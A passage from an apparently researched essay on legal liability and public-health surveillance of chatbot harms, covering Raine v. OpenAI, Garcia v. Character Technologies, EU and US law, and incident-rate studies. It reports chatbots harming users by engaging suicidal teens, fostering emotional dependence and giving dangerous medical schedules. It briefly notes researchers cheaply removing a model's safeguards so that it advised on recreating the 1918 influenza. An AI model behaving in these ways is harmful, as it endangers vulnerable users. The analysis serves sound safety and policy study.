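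That last request is an alternative design in the legal sense. Software would check each message for signs of danger. Above some threshold, the chatbot would stop, give a crisis line number and perhaps alert someone.

The Raines have good evidence that OpenAI could have built the alternative design. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The family later added that, until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that new guidelines then barred it from quitting the conversation. If so, OpenAI's earlier rules already included part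 of the alternative design.

It is harder to show that the change would not have made ChatGPT worse for other people. An automatic cut-off would also end conversations with novelists, nurses, and people who type what they could never tell a friend. A sudden refusal might feel like another rejection to someone in crisis. OpenAI could call a psychiatrist to testify that it is safer to keep talking and keep suggesting help. The Raines could respond by proposing a milder design, in which the chatbot keeps talking but never discusses suicide methods and offers to connect the user to a trained person. A plaintiff can choose which alternative design to defend, so it makes sense to choose one that has little effect on other users.

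The last step is to show that the alternative would have saved Adam. An expert could run the recorded messages through the modified system to find when it would have stepped in, but that wouldn't establish what Adam would have done next. He might have called the crisis line or opened a different chatbot. OpenAI's records might provide better evidence if the company has tried different safeguards on different groups of users and tracked what happened to them. Plaintiffs can demand such records in discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over evidence.

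A family might lose in court even with good statistics. Suppose a cut-off reduces suicides among users in crisis from 10 per 100,000 to 7. A health agency would probably want it, because it prevents three deaths in every ten. But a family relying on that figure could show only a 30 percent chance that the cut-off would have saved their child, and a civil court requires more than 50 percent. On statistics alone, an alternative design would have to prevent more than half of the deaths for any family to win.

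Families therefore need evidence about the particular person, and they have an advantage over most plaintiffs in product cases. Unlike a car, which leaves no transcript of the minutes before a crash, a chatbot leaves a chat log, which may show that the user was hesitating and what the chatbot replied.

OpenAI's later improvements may also help the family's case. After the family sued, the company announced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress (Insurance Journal, 2025). Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use later fixes to prove a product was defective, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability, and Raine is in a California court.

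### "Misuse" and the terms of service

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

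The argument about terms of service is weak. Misuse helps a manufacturer's defense mainly when the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. Brookings says that a driver who crashes at twice the speed limit can't reasonably blame the carmaker, but that AI companies can't credibly blame people for using a system in foreseeable ways. A company could easily foresee that teenagers would use a chatbot without asking their parents. OpenAI had also built software to detect messages about self-harm, so it plainly expected some.

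Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious defence, because they bear on whether ChatGPT caused his death. The 100 referrals could help either side, since they show that a safeguard was working but also that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversation continued.

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine with 11 other suits and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman, who now has the cases, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (late 2026) describes the families as still finding out whether the law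 can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law developed around physical objects. Courts have usually judged services, such as a doctor's advice, by the rules of negligence, and have seldom treated ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia as a product, after two people who relied on the book ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass, and suggested that software might be similar to the charts. A chatbot that answers questions about ibuprofen has something in common with both the book and the charts.

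The leading decision on chatbots came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, and had fallen in love with one based on *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then allow the case.

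In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She separated the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed, and held that the app was a product for claims about its design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) lists the defects Garcia alleged, including characters that imitated human mannerisms, a failure to confirm users' ages, and no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway's reasoning that the exchanges which may have harmed the boy directly were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

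The law professor Eric Goldman thinks this distinction is nonsense. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are a form of expression.

He is right about some features but not others. A court doesn't need to read any messages to decide whether an app should check users' ages. (Goldman separately objects that it may be unconstitutional for the government to require age checks.) But an automatic cut-off, the Raines' most direct alternative design, fits Conway's distinction worst because it depends entirely on what the user and the chatbot write.

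*Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) explains that trial courts have disagreed about whether other apps are products. In 2023 two judges considered very similar claims that social media companies had addicted children. The federal judge examined the platforms one feature at a time and let some product claims proceed. The California judge decided that the platforms were not products, but allowed the families to sue for negligence. In March 2026 a jury in the California cases found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, a verdict that SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls a landmark. Plaintiffs can therefore win even when a court decides that a platform is not a product, but only if they prove that the company was careless.

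Sharkey would decide whether something counts as a product by asking whether the claim concerns a grave and widespread risk to society. That test seems too broad, since a newspaper's medical column can mislead a million readers without becoming a product. Her description of why courts developed product liability suggests a better reason to treat a chatbot as a product. Its developer, like a bottling company, releases one design to millions of people and can test it first, whereas a doctor judges each patient's case separately.

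Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's underlying model began at Google and that Google contributed technology and cloud computing. Goldman fears that, on this reasoning, any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for whatever they build, and that big developers would respond by not sharing their models.

Sharkey welcomes liability for such companies and would extend it to some dangers that others add later. Her example is an image generator whose maker learns that people are retraining it on child abuse images. She relies on a 2019 Supreme Court decision about turbines to which others had added asbestos parts. But that was a maritime case, and the turbines required those parts. An image generator does not require abusive training data, so the precedent supports her argument less than she suggests.

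### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants in Garcia argued that the First Amendment blocked the suit because it protects their users' right to receive information. Conway accepted that they could raise that right, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because they had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count.

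Critics with different political views have objected to this part of the ruling. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls the result unfortunate. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, describes the judge's analysis as cursory. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, warned that without any First Amendment protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Goldman objects that speech consists of stringing words together.

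The critics are probably right that chatbot output deserves some protection as speech. But the families could still win, because people can be liable for fraud and defamation even though they commit both with words. The companies' best precedents are about art and publishing. In 1988, for instance, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. Osbourne recorded the same song for everyone and knew nothing about this listener, whereas a chatbot replies to one person, sometimes after that person has described a plan to die.

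OpenAI has another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of other people's material. The company raised it against the Raines, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News report. But ChatGPT writes its own answers. OpenAI can argue that they derive from other people's text and the user's questions, but a lot of human writing derives from similar sources. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI.

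The two defences also conflict, because if a chatbot's words are the company's own speech, they are hard to describe as somebody else's content. Goldman suggests that the defendants in Garcia may have emphasised their users' right to listen so that they could avoid saying who the speaker was.

In the social media cases, the California judge decided that Section 230 protected some features but not others. A chatbot developer should find this defence harder to use, because social media companies at least host posts that their users wrote.

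An appeals court might have resolved some of this in Garcia, but the case ended first. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case, which other courts can follow or ignore.

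### From 12 lawsuits to 33

The coordinated proceeding against OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco is growing quickly. In July 2026 it had about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December 1 it had 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

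The newer suits test parts of the theory that Raine does not. Tech Justice Law (2026), whose lawyers represent several plaintiffs, describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint says he had no history of mental illness, so OpenAI could not use the defence about earlier risk factors. But if the conversations stayed philosophical, a cut-off triggered by talk of suicide methods might never have activated, and his family may need a different alternative design, such as keeping children off the product. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what they say was psychosis brought on by ChatGPT, so they can testify about what they would have done if the chatbot had behaved differently.

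Cases about medical advice are closer to the warfarin example. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. An alternative design is easier to describe here, because a chatbot can refuse to write such a schedule and still explain what the drug does. In Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, the product is Google's Gemini on school-issued laptops, and the plaintiffs' daughter was 13. Google would have trouble arguing that it did not expect children to use it.

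Federal courts are also hearing some of the cases. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI over his suicide, while a separate case in state court concerns her death. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to make the estate wait for the state case (Daily Journal, 2026), so two courts may rule on his conversations with OpenAI's chatbot.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida. Their main charge is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The company advertised ChatGPT as safe when, the states say, it knew otherwise. A state can bring that claim without proving that a safer design would have saved anyone in particular.

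### Europe's new rules

European Union legislation has settled several points that American courts are still arguing about. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity.

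A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, and a claimant does not formally need to show an alternative design. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it keeps learning after release. The directive covers harms including death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to mental health, so a European with injuries like Hill's could claim. Terms of service cannot exclude this liability.

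The rules on evidence help claimants most. A person who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have discovery, but in many European countries it has been hard to get documents from an opponent. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply with a disclosure order, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

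A manufacturer also remains responsible after release. Under the 1985 directive, it could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. That defence no longer works if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that made its chatbot more flattering in a later version would be responsible for the change.

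The directive's coverage of bad advice is less certain. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong answer about ibuprofen is also information rather than a product. The claimant would reply, making the same distinction as Conway, that the defect lies in the software that generated the answer.

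A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the member states have until December 9 to pass them. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 product liability statute. A claimant in a country that misses the deadline cannot simply rely on the directive against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to seek compensation from the state.

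The EU gave up on a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system caused a loss. For example, it could have helped a person whom a hiring algorithm had unfairly rejected but who had not suffered the kind of injury that product liability covers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Such claims still depend on each country's ordinary negligence rules.

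### Bills in Congress

American legislators have proposed both increasing and reducing liability for AI failures. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Individuals, states and the federal government could bring cases. A company that deployed someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The bill would also void contract terms that waive users' rights, which would rule out some arguments like the one OpenAI made about Adam Raine.

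Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. A developer would be immune from civil suits over the system's errors if it published, and kept current, certain documents about how the model works and where it fails. The immunity would not cover recklessness, and the professional would remain responsible to the patient or client. This arrangement is reasonable where a trained person checks the AI's answers, but it would not apply to cases like Raine or Garcia, where nobody checked the chatbot's answers before they reached the user.

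Both bills went to committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Durbin and Lummis are retiring from the Senate that month, so other senators would have to reintroduce them.

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted for a broader shield that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Goldman thought it might have stopped suits like Garcia's, depending on the final wording.

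Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Brookings had already argued that "it's the algorithm's fault" should not count as a defence, because companies that profit from a system's ability to learn should also accept the risks.

### Harms without a plaintiff

Defect law works best when one person has a serious injury clearly linked to one product, and it works badly when many people each lose a little. The state attorneys general accuse ChatGPT of weakening users' critical thinking and giving poor tax advice. Even if both accusations are true, few users could prove that a chatbot made them think less clearly, and a lawyer would rarely take a case worth only a few hundred dollars. American product liability also usually excludes purely financial losses, and so does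 the European directive.

Organisations that bear the cost of many small harms also have trouble suing. Four school districts wanted social media companies to pay for their platforms' effects on children's mental health. In November 2026 a California appeals court agreed with a lower court that the districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

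Serious individual cases often end without a public finding. Google and Character.AI settled suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas together without disclosing the terms, the newspaper Dawn reports. Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) reports that Snap and TikTok also settled on undisclosed terms with the plaintiff in the social media case, just before the trial that Meta and YouTube lost. Families have good reasons to settle, since a trial may be years away and they could lose. But other developers then don't learn which design failed, and the next family still has to prove the defect.

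Settlement can also leave the most important evidence private. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets. She could have pressed for them in court, and a jury might have read them, but the case settled four months later.

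## What does treating AI failures as a public-health hazard involve?

Public-health officials start with a population, whereas lawyers in the chatbot suits start with one injury and work back to whoever caused it. The officials take much the same steps whether the hazard is measles, lead paint or a chatbot. They define what counts as a case, count the cases, and divide by the number of people exposed to get a rate. Then they look for whatever makes the rate higher in some groups than in others, try to change it, and measure again to see whether the change worked. They call the continuous collection of these data surveillance.

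Researchers have tried parts of this method on AI using news reports, and OpenAI has tried parts of it on its own users.

### Deciding what counts as a case

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend settling four things before counting anything: who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. In their main example, the population is conversations in which Americans turn to a chatbot for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations each year involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

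Under this definition, a case is a bad reply, whether or not anyone was hurt. Counting deaths instead would give a far smaller number. Experts can disagree about which replies are bad. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who graded the chatbot's replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in two public collections of news reports: the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories about chatbots left only three incidents, with four victims. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same year, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries about large groups, one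 of them based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. The total for 2025 therefore ranged from four to about 110,000, depending on the source and the counting rule.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger count, classifying 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. The most common harms to individual children were to their dignity or identity (475 incidents, 316 of them involving sexualisation), followed by psychological harms (409, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm). Sexualisation may be more likely to be reported than dependence, so these figures don't show that it is more common. A fake nude picture can lead to a police complaint and a news story, while a child who slowly gives up friends for a chatbot may never do anything that a journalist would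 report.

Jiao and colleagues also recorded the main failure behind each incident. In 779 cases it was how people had deployed or governed the system, in 297 it was misuse, in only 196 it was a malfunction of the model, and in the other 59 it concerned privacy. At a high school in the Baltimore area, for example, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues blame the severity on the procedure that followed the alert, since software makes such mistakes all the time. The proportions are tentative because the two people classifying the failures agreed only moderately.

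### Why a count is not a risk

Suppose hospitals report 40 bleeds after chatbot advice about blood thinners in one year and 80 in the next. If the number of people asking chatbots for this advice rose from 100,000 to 400,000, the rate halved, from 40 to 20 per 100,000. The count could also have doubled because doctors began asking their patients about chatbots, even if the advice did just as much harm in both years.

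Measuring how often an AI system causes harm requires a denominator, such as the number of people who made a request, and choosing one is difficult. For the same set of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of weekly users but only 0.01 percent of messages. Users are sometimes the wrong group to count, because the people harmed may not be users. In 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nudes of female classmates who had never used the app.

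Self-driving cars are a rare case where both collisions and mileage are recorded. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these official records with the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for late reporting didn't raise the correlation much.

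Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The data are consistent with either safer cars or no change in safety.

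### Six phases

Few AI harms have a measure of exposure for calculating rates that is as good as miles driven. Abraham and colleagues propose that experts place each kind of harm in one of six phases, much as governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to act on unreliable case counts.

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has reported an incident, possibly because nobody is looking.
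2. Rare occurrence: incidents are scattered and the rate is very low.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents increase faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has levelled off but remains high.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but safeguards have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

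A harm can also move backwards through the phases if a safeguard stops working. Naming a phase is meant to match it with a response, such as early-warning monitoring for a rare harm and audits for a spreading one.

Abraham and colleagues first had a computer assign the phases. For cars, they applied the same rules to news reports and to California's collision records, and the phases matched in only 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. They therefore want a panel of experts to assign the phases, using the statistics as one input.

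To show that this could work, they read the news reports themselves and picked out three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. This is a weak test, because they presumably knew the history already. They also assumed that companies don't make their cars more dangerous over time, which is one of the things surveillance is supposed to check. They admit that the turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

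Their second case study covers 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a substitute and adjusted for public attention using Google searches. By this measure, the risk jumped in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the following 43 months. They link the increase to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, so something else must explain the jump.

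The label they chose for those 43 months is also debatable. Under their own six-phase rules, the period counted as "endemic and mitigated", because the risk was only moderately high and was slowly falling. They changed this to "unmitigated", arguing that no outside measure had been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level. They do credit an August 2020 TikTok policy with lowering the risk, but there were hardly any incidents to prevent then.

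The two case studies differ most in what anyone could do about the harm. After one of its cars killed the pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, Uber immediately suspended its self-driving operations. Nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have copied. ChatGPT is more like the cars in this respect, since OpenAI can change it for everyone at once.

### A million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07 percent for signs of possible psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* notes that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million people with signs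 of possible suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with signs of possible psychosis or mania. Some people are in more than one group, so the numbers can't be added.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates a lot, and that its detector has the same problem with false alarms as the sensors for drunk drivers. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the suicide figure the following August. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had not published a comparable figure for its chatbot, Gemini, by May 2026.

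None of this shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. NPR cites a survey in which 3 in 10 American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health, so many users were probably struggling before they opened the app.

It isn't clear whether 0.15 percent is high. In US government surveys, a little over 1 percent of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If planning typically lasts one week, about 0.025 percent of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, far below ChatGPT's figure. If it lasts three months, about 0.3 percent would be, twice ChatGPT's figure. The comparison is also rough because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and some people planning suicide never mention it to a chatbot.

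To find out whether the chatbot makes people worse, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar people who don't use it or users randomly given a different version. The estimate of 1.2 million people is useful even without that answer. If a better reply persuaded one in a thousand of them to call a crisis line, 1,200 more people would call every week.

### Is the harm growing faster than the use?

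Mengesha and colleagues think trends are more reliable than totals. If journalists notice one case in fifty both this year and next, the totals will be far too low, but a doubling of news reports will still mean a doubling of cases. They estimate trends in exposure and in harm per exposure separately. A problem is "escalating" if harm per exposure is rising and exposure is not falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is not, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is steady or rising, and "receding" if neither is rising. If the data are too poor to tell, they call it "unclassifiable".

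They estimate that Americans' conversations with chatbots about self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while bad replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with a bad reply fell from 60 percent to about a third. They classify the problem as "mitigating", although the total number of bad replies grew by two-thirds. When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the probability of that classification was only 59 percent. The probability of "escalating" was 10 percent, and the remaining 32 percent or so was unclassifiable.

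The totals are probably much too high, because they use failure rates from tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. OpenAI says that these rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The threefold rise in exposure reflects only growth in the number of users, because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent to both years.

Despite these problems, hard tests can still show the trend in harm if failures on them fall at the same pace as failures in real conversations. OpenAI's figures for its autumn 2025 update allow a partial check. On the hard tests for suicide and self-harm, the failure rate fell from 23 to 9 percent, a drop of 61 percent, and the company estimated a similar drop of 65 percent in real use. The gap was wider for psychosis and mania, where failures fell by 89 percent on the tests but 65 percent in real use, and for emotional reliance, where they fell by 94 percent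 and 80 percent. Hard tests can therefore exaggerate progress, though apparently not for suicide and self-harm.

The method also works poorly for deliberate harm, because nobody records failed attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### What raises the risk and what might lower it

Heavy use is one suspected risk factor. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants largely chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply talk to it more. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that researchers then suggested that ChatGPT remind people to take a break during very long sessions. Some employees thought the study was too small and badly designed, and OpenAI didn't pursue the idea until months later,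 after reports that some users had been severely affected. The criticism of the study may have been fair, but a reminder is such a small intervention that even weak evidence might have justified it.

The Haddon matrix is a tool for finding such measures. William Haddon, a doctor who became the first head of the US government's road-safety agency, created it by combining the division into person, product and surroundings with a second division into before, during and after the event. In a car crash, sobriety belongs in the cell for the person before the event, a crumple zone in the cell for the product during it, and a fast ambulance in the cell for the surroundings afterwards.

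Emotional dependence on a chatbot fits less neatly because it has no moment of impact. In the version below, "during" is the period when someone increasingly turns to the chatbot instead of other people.

| | Person | Product | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Knows that a chatbot is built to be agreeable; gets help with loneliness or grief | Estimates users' ages; avoids romantic language with minors | Parental controls; clubs, friends and affordable therapy |
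| During | Notices the hours spent and tells someone | Suggests breaks; detects a pattern across many conversations; encourages contact with other people | A parent, friend or teacher who notices the withdrawal and asks about it |
| After | Cuts down gradually, with treatment if necessary | Gives notice before removing a familiar model; offers a route to human help | Doctors who ask about chatbot use; a place to report what happened |

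OpenAI already takes some of the measures in the product column. Since August 2026 it has automatically given users a restricted version of ChatGPT if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the company's rules for this version forbid romantic language and the encouragement of emotional dependence. But teenagers can set the chatbot to be warmer and more enthusiastic, which may work against those rules. OpenAI has also developed a way to recognise danger that builds up over many messages, but describes it as focused on self-harm and harm to others, not dependence.

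In practice, the third row, "after", has the fewest measures in it. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which some users had become attached to, and brought it back for paying customers within days because so many people complained. If OpenAI had planned for the "after" stage, it might have warned users before withdrawing the model.

The last step is to measure again, because a safeguard may not work in practice. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that found that OpenAI's alerts had not reached parents. OpenAI's own five-step process also ends with checking whether a change made people safer, but the public has to trust the company's result until someone outside the company can repeat the check.

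### Systemic risk

Surveillance works on harms that have already happened many times, so it is of little use against a harm that would be catastrophic the first time. This is partly why lawmakers have turned to the idea of systemic risk.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" narrowly. The risk must come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks and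 report serious incidents. An official code of practice names four risks they must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

This definition overlaps only partly with what a health agency would worry about. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. An app of that size could make many teenagers dependent even if it ran on a fairly simple model, but the harm would fall outside the definition because it did not come from advanced capabilities. A health agency would count those teenagers regardless of how much computation had gone into the model. The Act also requires developers to collect data on their systems after release, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

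The legal scholars Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), use "systemic" in another sense. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting with research and development, as well as its particular uses. One of their reasons is that developers can't control what happens to a general-purpose model after release. They describe an experiment in which MIT researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues also argue that separate laws for every risk would be slow and leave gaps, and that officials can't foresee every new danger. They favour requiring approval for new systems before release.

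Because nobody can calculate the costs and benefits of AI with any confidence, Arbel and colleagues recommend a "maximin" approach, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied strictly, that rule ignores how unlikely the worst outcome may be, and it could justify stopping almost any powerful technology. But they say they don't want to ban AI research, only to add rules where there are now almost none.

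The incidents involving children suggest a limit to Arbel and colleagues' proposal. If Jiao and colleagues classified the incidents correctly, most of the failures arose from how someone deployed or governed a system, and an inspector who examined only the model before release would have missed many of them. The school's weapons detector, for example, might have passed. This is a reason to regulate uses as well, which Arbel and colleagues accept. It doesn't weaken the case for inspecting models that could help someone make a virus.

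### Who compensates the injured?

Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation seldom compensates people is most serious where the regulation also stops them from suing. Her example is a 2008 US Supreme Court decision about a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient. The Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer under state law because federal regulators had approved the device. If AI companies obtained a similar rule, government approval of a chatbot could prevent someone like the man with the bleeding stomach from bringing any claim.

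Kaminski thinks that lawsuits give injured people respect as well as compensation, and help regulators learn about harms that the rules missed. Without lawsuits, the rules can go out of date, and officials who try to update them may come to depend on the companies they regulate. She also worries that experts can disguise political choices as technical ones. The change of label from "mitigated" to "unmitigated" in the deepfake study is a small example. Abraham and colleagues explained their choice openly, but a minister who saw only the final label would not know about it.

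Governments can regulate to prevent harm and also let people sue when it happens. American regulators set safety standards for cars, and people hurt by defective cars can still sue. The EU has the AI Act for prevention and the new Product Liability Directive for compensation. Arbel and colleagues want strict rules in advance, but they also want lawsuits, partly because a suit over a small harm can expose a faulty system before it causes a large one.

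With vaccines, the same evidence can serve both purposes. American health agencies collect reports of side effects, and in 1986 Congress created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. Officials keep a table of injuries known to follow particular vaccines. If a listed injury appears within a set time, they presume the vaccine caused it, and the patient doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. In exchange, Congress restricted lawsuits against the manufacturers.

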